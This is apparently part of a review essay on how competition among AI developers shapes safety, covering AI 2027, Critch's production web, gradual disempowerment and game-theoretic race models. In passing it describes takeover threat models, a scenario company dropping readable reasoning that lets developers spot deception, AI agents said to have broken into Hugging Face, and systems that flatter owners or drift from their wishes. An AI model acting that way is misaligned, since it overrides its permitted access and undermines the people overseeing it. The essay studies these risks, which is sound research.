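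A later update moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. These revisions are about the speed of progress, so they don't show whether a company would slow down when it found warning signs.

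The scenario's description of the industry is easier to check against events. Its leading company has revenue of $35 billion in 2026. By late 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $70 billion and OpenAI's was approaching that figure, so the forecast looks too low, though a rate late in the year overstates the year's total. The scenario also puts one company well ahead of its American rivals, whereas the real leaders are almost level. The follow-up, with three close competitors, is more accurate on this point.

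OpenBrain's two-month lead matters for the fork because it gives the company time for safety work, even if its leaders are reluctant to use it that way. Companies that are level have no such time, and each would need some assurance about what the others would do before slowing down.

### Does a fixed race make takeover look inevitable?

Readers of an argument that assumes nobody will stop may conclude that stopping is impossible. They might then decide that the only choices are to solve alignment in time or to win the race, and a company that acts on this belief makes the race worse. In *AI 2027*, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies use a version of this reasoning when they insist that powerful AI is inevitable and that America has to be first.

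Cotra replies that the assumption is a starting point for discussing how to avoid a takeover, and planned for a colleague, Holden Karnofsky, to relax it in later posts. Cotra thinks people around the world might coordinate to be more careful, but only after much preparation and with wider agreement about the risks of racing. On this view, describing the race can help stop it. The reply fits the essay's argument, since its conclusion is explicitly conditional on the assumption, but the essay does not explain what could stop Magma.

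Carlsmith has a stronger answer, because the argument includes ways people might change course. Accidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Carlsmith points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons. These precedents show that people don't always follow strong incentives, though AI may offer companies and governments larger and quicker rewards than cloning does.

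*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a forecast and doesn't recommend either ending as a plan, though it does favor the choice to slow down over the choice to race. The slowdown ending was written partly to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so the race isn't inevitable even within the scenario. Still, that ending depends on a close vote and then on a government that continues to compete with China.

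In 2026 the same team gave a fuller answer in a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast about it describes a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves a decade for alignment work. The plan aims for several companies in several countries to advance slowly "instead of racing each other in secrecy", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo also describes openness about research as the plan's way of preventing a race.

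This plan is meant to change the competition itself. If each country can see what the other is doing, it has less reason to rush for fear that the other is secretly ahead. Both governments would still have to agree to the plan and keep to it, and a story can show how that might work without showing that it is likely. Mathematical race models are better suited to estimating when rivals would keep such a deal, and the attempted slowdown of 2026 offers some real-world evidence.

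### Which safety methods each argument expects companies to adopt

Cotra's assumptions imply that companies will widely adopt safety methods that solve everyday problems, such as a model using prejudiced language or deleting a customer's code, because those problems make a product hard to sell. These basic methods may do little to prevent a takeover, but once the product sells, a company has no commercial reason to go further. Adoption of costly methods for detecting hidden motives should therefore be low. Cotra treats the race as fixed, and so doesn't address whether a company would adopt more of these costly methods if its rivals fell behind.

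Carlsmith's argument implies that adoption of alignment methods will vary between companies and over time. Companies that face legal liability, strict regulation or customers who insist on reliability would accept a higher alignment tax than those that don't. Adoption would rise after a serious accident and fall when a careful company starts losing to a careless one. This forecast is more useful for studying companies but harder to prove wrong, because almost any pattern of adoption could fit some mixture of these pressures.

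In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain is under pressure from a close rival and chooses quick fixes that make warning signs go away over shelving its best model. It shelves the model only when a committee with government members votes for it. If real companies behave the same way, they will keep safeguards that barely slow them down throughout a race, but give up those that slow them down a lot unless an outside body insists on them.

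Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets developers check it for signs of deception. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up this safeguard in March 2027 for a method that passes information between a model's steps as long lists of numbers, which could carry over 1,000 times more information than words. *AI 2027* judged that no leading company had yet done this in a frontier model, and guessed that the performance gain was still too small to justify the extra cost of training. It expected the trade-off to be much better by April 2027. In the follow-up with three close competitors, one company keeps readable reasoning for longer to protect its reputation for reliability, but falls behind and then switches as well.

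## Threat models in which competition is the cause

In the takeover arguments, an AI system seeks power and the race makes people slower to stop it. Other researchers describe catastrophes in which companies, and later governments, hand decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. No system in these accounts plots against anyone, and no company intends harm. These researchers see competition as the cause, though critics argue that the real cause is still misaligned AI.

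### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021) told the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build software that advises managers, who find that they can let it run their staff directly.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes even chief executives.
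3. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all of its human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are harming consumers. The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail.
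5. People realise that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, but by then they depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends with human extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

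Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter which agent, such as a person, company or AI system, takes which step. It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one agent. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one person gets distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by stopping that person alone.

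In the production web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding companies that produce faster. Shutting down one company's AI wouldn't help much, because another company would take its place. Critch therefore wants researchers to look for ways to reduce competitive pressure and help companies cooperate, as well as ways to align individual systems.

Competition drives every step of this story, but Critch never describes a version in which weaker competition changes the ending. He says nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for years and that customers can rebel. Because the story is about pressure on every business that could use AI, it explains less about whether a frontier developer would shorten its safety tests when a rival catches up.

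The post also contains an early version of the charge of neglect. Critch worried that the researchers who did technical work on extinction from AI hardly overlapped with those who did technical work on group processes. But Critch listed exceptions, including a 2016 paper on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety, and thought that people in the humanities and social sciences were doing most of this work. If that impression was accurate, some people in the field were studying competition in 2021, but its technical researchers were paying it little attention.

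### Why would an aligned company harm its shareholders?

In comments on the post, several alignment researchers argued that Critch had described an ordinary alignment failure. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the management software wasn't pursuing its owners' goals. Paul Christiano asked how a company could lose the aim of benefiting shareholders if all its AI systems shared it. An aligned company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition would make it produce a lot, but wouldn't determine who benefited from the proceeds. If water ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure water for people as other machines worked to secure electricity.

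Christiano also doubted that looking after people would cost enough to lose the race. Suppose investors save 99% of their income on average, while one investor saves 95% and lives on the rest. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is even smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved. The investor's wealth then grows by a factor of

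10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

and the investor keeps about 69% of the original share. Christiano thought that war or insecure property rights were more likely to ruin people than this slow disadvantage, which would make treaties important.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, a board of directors meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. The boards have the same problem as the two companies that would both be better off if both kept their monitors.

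Even a system with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right has almost no chance of getting a million decisions right in a row.

Christiano answered Critch that a system that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. They disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch was willing to call a system highly aligned if it followed its owners' instructions, while Christiano expected an aligned system to protect its owners from disaster even when they weren't checking.

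Another commenter suggested that they also had a factual disagreement about how much work the check-ins would take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, and boards dropped it only to keep up with rivals, competition would deserve much of the blame. If each check-in took a large fraction of the effort of training the system, the underlying problem would be that the system was hard to align.

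Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let the process run to the end. A few great powers control a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much smaller dangers. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them, and those leaders could force a slowdown. Critch was less confident, and estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single system.

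Rohin Shah, who was then writing a newsletter about alignment research, thought the story would no longer be very plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do more good by working on alignment, but that what interested them should usually matter more than this difference. Critch agreed enthusiastically about interests, but still wanted more newcomers to work on cooperation, because large technology companies already had reasons to make their systems do what the companies wanted.

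### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Both sides expect companies to automate, so the spread of automation is not evidence for either. They disagree about what would happen to human control under various conditions.

| Observation | If misalignment is the main cause | If competition is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods improve | People keep or regain control | Companies trust their systems more and check them less |
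| The same model runs companies in sheltered and in fiercely competitive markets | Control slips at similar rates | Control slips faster where competition is fierce |
| Investigators examine how one company lost control | The system misread or evaded its instructions | The owners knowingly removed the checks |
| One company withdraws its AI | The harm from that company stops | Rivals take over its work and the total harm barely changes |

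Comparing markets would be especially useful because the model stays the same. Researchers would still have to allow for other differences, since a company sheltered from competition may automate slowly simply because its equipment is old.

Existing cases offer some support for each reading. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company wanting them to, which fits the first reading. Uber's little-used safeguard against inattentive operators looks more like the second, although Raji and Dobbe don't blame a rival. Neither case involves an economy that can run without people.

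### How society could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because the systems need people to run them. If AI does that work instead, people lose this hidden source of influence, and their votes and purchases count for less too.

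**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to paying workers. People earn money by working, and companies make what those people want to buy. If AI replaces workers, most people lose their income and companies have less reason to serve them.

Competition makes it hard for any company to hold back from automating. A company that insists on human oversight will make decisions more slowly than its rivals. Companies can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. As workers and employers come to expect automation, they also invest less in training, which makes human workers even less competitive.

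**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them. This has limited how harmful ideas can be, because a belief that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other without that limit.

In culture, the competition is for attention and company. AI companions offer unlimited patience, and AI-made songs and stories are cheap and easy to tailor to each person. Once much of social life passes through AI, anyone who avoids AI loses touch with other people. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of machines helping to spread a cultural pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users could then easily get other companies' models to behave like it.

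**The state.** Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive. AI could put every state in that position. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, but a government with automated forces would have less to fear from disobedience.

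In this threat model, the competition is between states. A country that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may lose power to one that gives these jobs to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems, which might be expected to correct one another, could also make one another worse. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to influence both laws and public attitudes. If a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, its citizens would depend on it for their income, and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

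Laws could require human oversight of important decisions. But the more such a law costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. The paper therefore treats limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and its authors don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading technical conference, has since published a version of the argument as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

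### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, raises much the same objection as Christiano. People who lose their wages can still own shares, and aligned AI can invest on their behalf. Davidson accepts that this could make a few people extremely powerful and leave everyone else with little influence. But he argues that only a few dozen people run the dominant governments and AI companies, and that they would have no obvious reason to compete until they lost power themselves, especially if honest AI advisers warned them in time. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

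Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, a scenario with about 20 frontier companies in several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers like AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, so companies stop selling models that tell the truth about those dangers. Eventually the companies deceive themselves too. Rival countries can't agree to stop because none will let another country's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify a promise.

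Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. It depends heavily on the structure of the industry, since the leaders of a few companies could probably agree to stop, but the leaders of hundreds might not. The outcome therefore varies with the number of competitors, whereas every version of the production web ends the same way.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that the answer depends on what alignment means. If it means doing what the developer wants and approves of, people could lose power even with aligned AI. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the person formally in charge. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is spent. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy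 owned the land and had political connections, yet it missed out on most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

The royal example is weaker than it looks, because the kings did not lose power gradually without anyone noticing. As another participant in the exchange pointed out, Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave up power partly because they feared revolution.

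Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of conflict. In those scenarios, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and resist, perhaps before very powerful AI exists, because they will respond to what they think it will do. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't stop the process. But their answer mostly explains why resistance would fail, and doesn't consider when it might succeed. Jedlička shows that resistance could change the outcome, but not that it would be strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

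### A cause or an amplifier

Recent classifications of AI risks differ on where competition belongs. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of society. They treat competition as a "risk amplifier" rather than a cause. Amplifiers, which also include accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures, make all three kinds of risk more likely and more severe. But competition drives one of the paper's example scenarios, the production web, from beginning to end.

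In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list competitive deployment as a separate pathway from autonomous misalignment, harmful human use and organisational failure, and warn that these pathways may need different safeguards.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a separate risk that is unintentional, involves many agents and isn't caused by any single agent or event. In its example, AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. Much of the protection would then have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

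Some of this disagreement is about which way of classifying risks is more convenient. Categories of AI risk overlap, and researchers at MIT have catalogued many risks that don't fit into just one. Critch gives an example in which a faulty warning system starts a war between two countries that have each promised to annihilate an attacker. Either better engineering or an end to the standoff could prevent the accident.

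But the choice affects how much safety alignment research can be expected to buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment alone carries a 4% risk of catastrophe and misuse alone carries 2%. If competition is an amplifier that doubles both, the total is

2 × (4% + 2%) = 12%

If competition is instead a separate cause that adds 6%, the total is also about 12%:

4% + 2% + 6% = 12%

Solving alignment would reduce the total to 4% in the first case, but only to 8% in the second. Ending the competition would reduce it to 6% in both. The label therefore doesn't affect the value of reducing competition here, but it makes a large difference to how much danger remains once alignment is solved.

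Christiano thinks competition mostly makes the risk from misaligned AI worse, because it pushes companies to use systems that aren't properly aligned. Critch thinks competition can also be a cause of harm, because each company's AI may serve its owners well enough to stay in use while the AIs together put people out of power.

### Safer products in a dangerous economy

In all these accounts, companies have good reasons to adopt alignment methods that improve their products. A company wants management software that follows instructions and doesn't ruin the business. In the discussion under the post, Critch predicted that companies would deploy AI once it was reliable enough to benefit the people who owned or used it. They would have no commercial reason to wait until it was reliable enough to preserve human control of the whole economy.

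Measures that keep people involved will probably do much worse. Regular check-ins with a board or human approval of large purchases slow a company down even if its AI is well aligned. Companies are likely to drop these measures first in the most competitive markets, unless a law or an agreement binds their rivals too. In Davidson's pessimistic scenario, companies also drop honesty about long-term dangers, because customers may not want to hear it. But he notes that models have to be truthful where people can check the answers, and that this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

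Cotra's takeover argument leads to a similar forecast, but the remaining danger in it comes from a model's hidden motives. Better alignment methods could remove those motives if companies used them. In Critch's view, people could have less control even then, because a company that trusts its AI has less reason to keep checking it.

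## Mathematical models of an AI race

Since at least 2013, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to try to work out how much safety a company would give up if its rival drew closer. Stories such as the production web show how competition could lead to disaster, but they don't answer that question. Researchers vary the level of competition in their models and calculate how the danger changes, so this work is a clear exception to the claim that safety researchers leave competition out.

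### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

- **Capability (*c*).** This is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- **Safety (*s*).** Each team chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
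- **Score.** A team's score is its capability minus its safety, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score finishes first and wins.
- **Disaster.** Only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity (*e*).** This is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

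Each team chooses its own safety level. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own level.

The easiest case to work through is the one in which everybody knows everybody's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The second team can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
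- It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and expects almost *s* − *d*.

The second team stays back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

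With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and slightly less if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If enmity rises to 1 while the lead and the technology stay the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader would need a lead of 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second to take full precautions.

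Everyone in this model judges the danger correctly. The leader knowingly runs an 80% risk of disaster because extra caution would let a rival that is taking even fewer precautions win the race.

### More teams and more information

In practice nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the possible capabilities. They compare teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own and teams that know nobody's. If capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

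| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams would be if they were the only ones racing. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

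The danger is lowest when teams know nothing about where they stand in the race. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting a precaution would win the race, but it does know that the cut would make any victory less safe. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut precautions.

The effect of information on risk differs between models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that rivals who reveal their capabilities may also discover that they are far apart, and then compete less. They find that a race is less risky when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small edge in performance almost determines who wins.

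### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* makes a single choice, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two rivals that can wait. The researchers have states in mind, but note that similar dynamics occur between technology companies.

In each round, a player either waits or deploys a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both players. As the players learn more about the technology, they can deploy the same version more safely. Each player therefore has a reason to wait, but also to fear that the other will deploy first.

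One result is that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In an example with low enmity between two players, one is ahead and the other behind. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both players can hold back until the laggard has caught up, and even then they use a weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A researcher who reduces the risk from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely, because both players would stop waiting.

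Economists call this risk compensation. A similar problem arises when alignment work makes a system just safe enough to sell. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research is harmful. If bitter rivals are already deploying their most powerful technology, making it safer reduces the danger. In other cases, they suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety improvement until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risk-taking.

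The second result is that a closer race can be more dangerous or safer, depending on how much risk the laggard takes when it is behind. A laggard with little chance of winning, or little to lose from coming second, waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if that laggard catches up. But a laggard that badly wants to win, and whose weaker technology has a fair chance of working, deploys it before learning to use it safely. If that laggard catches up, it can get the same performance at a lower risk, so the race becomes safer. The leader may also take more risk to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

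In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a bigger lead always makes the winner safer. The difference matters for policy because slowing down the second-place company could make it either give up or take more risks. Stafford and colleagues calculate the lowest risk the players could settle on, so real rivals might do worse.

### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The main result is that, in the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies increases both the total effort put into speed and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

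They also find that above a critical number of companies, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, each company expects to gain from reaching AGI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful AGI is worth $1 trillion to the winner and that a catastrophe costs every company $3 trillion. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the winner expects a gain:

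0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = $0.2 trillion

If new competitors push the risk up to 30%, the winner expects a loss:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −$0.2 trillion

According to Dziuda's account of the research from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a company that quits still suffers if another company causes a catastrophe, and it gives up its own chance of the prize. This could help explain why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why some ask for regulation that would also bind their rivals.

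Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four kinds of policy, each of which helps in some circumstances:

- **Consolidation.** With fewer companies, each puts a smaller share of its resources into speed.
- **Control of resources such as computing power.** Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few companies it can also make AGI safer, because the companies spend some of the extra on safety. In a crowded market it makes AGI more dangerous.
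- **Commitments.** If one company can convince the others that it will go more slowly, they slow down too.
- **A cautious public project.** A government project that puts safety first could encourage private companies to be more careful.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) weakens the case for consolidation, having reached a very different result a year earlier. In its model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, the most reckless player determines how much risk everyone takes, and additional players make the race less reckless. The same economist helped to write both papers, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions. A regulator deciding on a merger would need to know which assumptions fit the industry.

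*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule, set to serve the companies' joint interests, limited the share of computing power each could use to make models more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

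Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and then adjusted the model until racing companies behaved that way, so these figures are not findings. The comparisons between policies are more informative. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk only to about 54%, because the companies would still be rushing. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down only part of the way. Gan therefore agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that one company's restraint can influence others, but expects much less from it than from a common rule.

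### When rivals restrain themselves

Many people compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player collective action problem like the earlier one over monitors. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, rejects the comparison. If the comparison is wrong, companies might slow down without a law, as long as they trusted each other to do the same. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield looked for conditions that make such cooperation more likely. All three worked at OpenAI, so people at a leading developer were writing about this problem years before the current race.

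Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking companies would restrain themselves. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment and can see what the other is doing.

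The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge, because a company that pauses can expect fear of disaster to stop its rival from racing ahead. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its best model for several months can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and so has more reason to break an understanding. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they see. Frontier developers make new decisions every few weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the real industry on this point.

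*Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that, when the danger is high enough, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If neither can see clearly whether the other has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing, hoping the other will stop first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe harms a company equally whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when the company compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can be deterred because the danger depends on how far ahead of safety knowledge the leading company is, and pausing can keep the danger from growing. Better evidence of danger could therefore slow a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in the 2025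 paper's, because it would do so only if companies believed that their own restraint made a catastrophe less likely.

### An experimental race

Mathematical models assume that players calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people actually do. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who each played a company competing against one other company.

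In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Each round also paid a small amount:

| | Competitor chooses Safe | Competitor chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

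The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against an opponent who never did, would finish half a step ahead and expect about 99. Each player therefore had a strong reason to get slightly ahead, and a reason to stop the other from doing so.

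Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. Participants' scores on a separate test of willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked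 for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The results fit better with models in which companies copy each other's risk-taking than with models in which each company responds only to the size of the danger.

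### Is safety a single number with a known price?

Most of these models represent safety as a single quantity, and more of it slows development. A real company runs monitors, tests its models, protects them from theft and changes how it trains them, and it can drop one of these measures while keeping the others. The race models describe competition in detail but don't distinguish between these measures. The technical agendas cover the measures in detail but leave out competition. Neither is enough to predict which safeguard a company under pressure would give up first.

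The models also assume that companies know the alignment tax. In *Racing to the Precipice*, full safety always costs one unit of capability. The model is easy to extend by letting full safety cost *k* units instead, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks*. To overtake, the second team must now cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*/*k*, and the same steps as before give

leader's safety = *d*/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1.

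With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, halving the tax from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. At a tax of 0.2, the leader can take full precautions. In reality, a company may not know the tax until it has built the safeguard, and it may lose the race if it guesses too low.

Safety can also win customers, so some of it doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. In the forum discussion *AI arms race*, a reader made a similar objection to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, arguing that an AI system needs at least some safety to work well in the real world. Modellers can answer by counting as safety only the precautions that don't help a company to compete. The race then threatens only the precautions that customers don't notice or won't pay for. This answers the objection, but the models then apply to fewer precautions, and someone else has to work out which ones. Which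 precautions these are can also change, for example when customers begin to compare AI systems on honesty.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model could include uncertain capabilities or different levels of enmity, but think the simple version provides useful insights. Stafford and colleagues tested several variations, including more than two players and disasters that mainly harm whoever causes them, and their main results held. Gan also varied the assumptions and found that the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed if the period it covers is shorter than about 13 months. These checks make the results more credible, but in all of these models a more cautious competitor still loses ground.

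### Doubts about the race itself

Some critics think there is much less to win than the models assume. Arbel and Tokson (2026) make this argument in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, mainly about the United States and China. They point out that AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon. Knowledge also spreads to competitors, who can see from the leader's releases what is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Customers can also switch easily between AI products, so being first may not bring lasting dominance.

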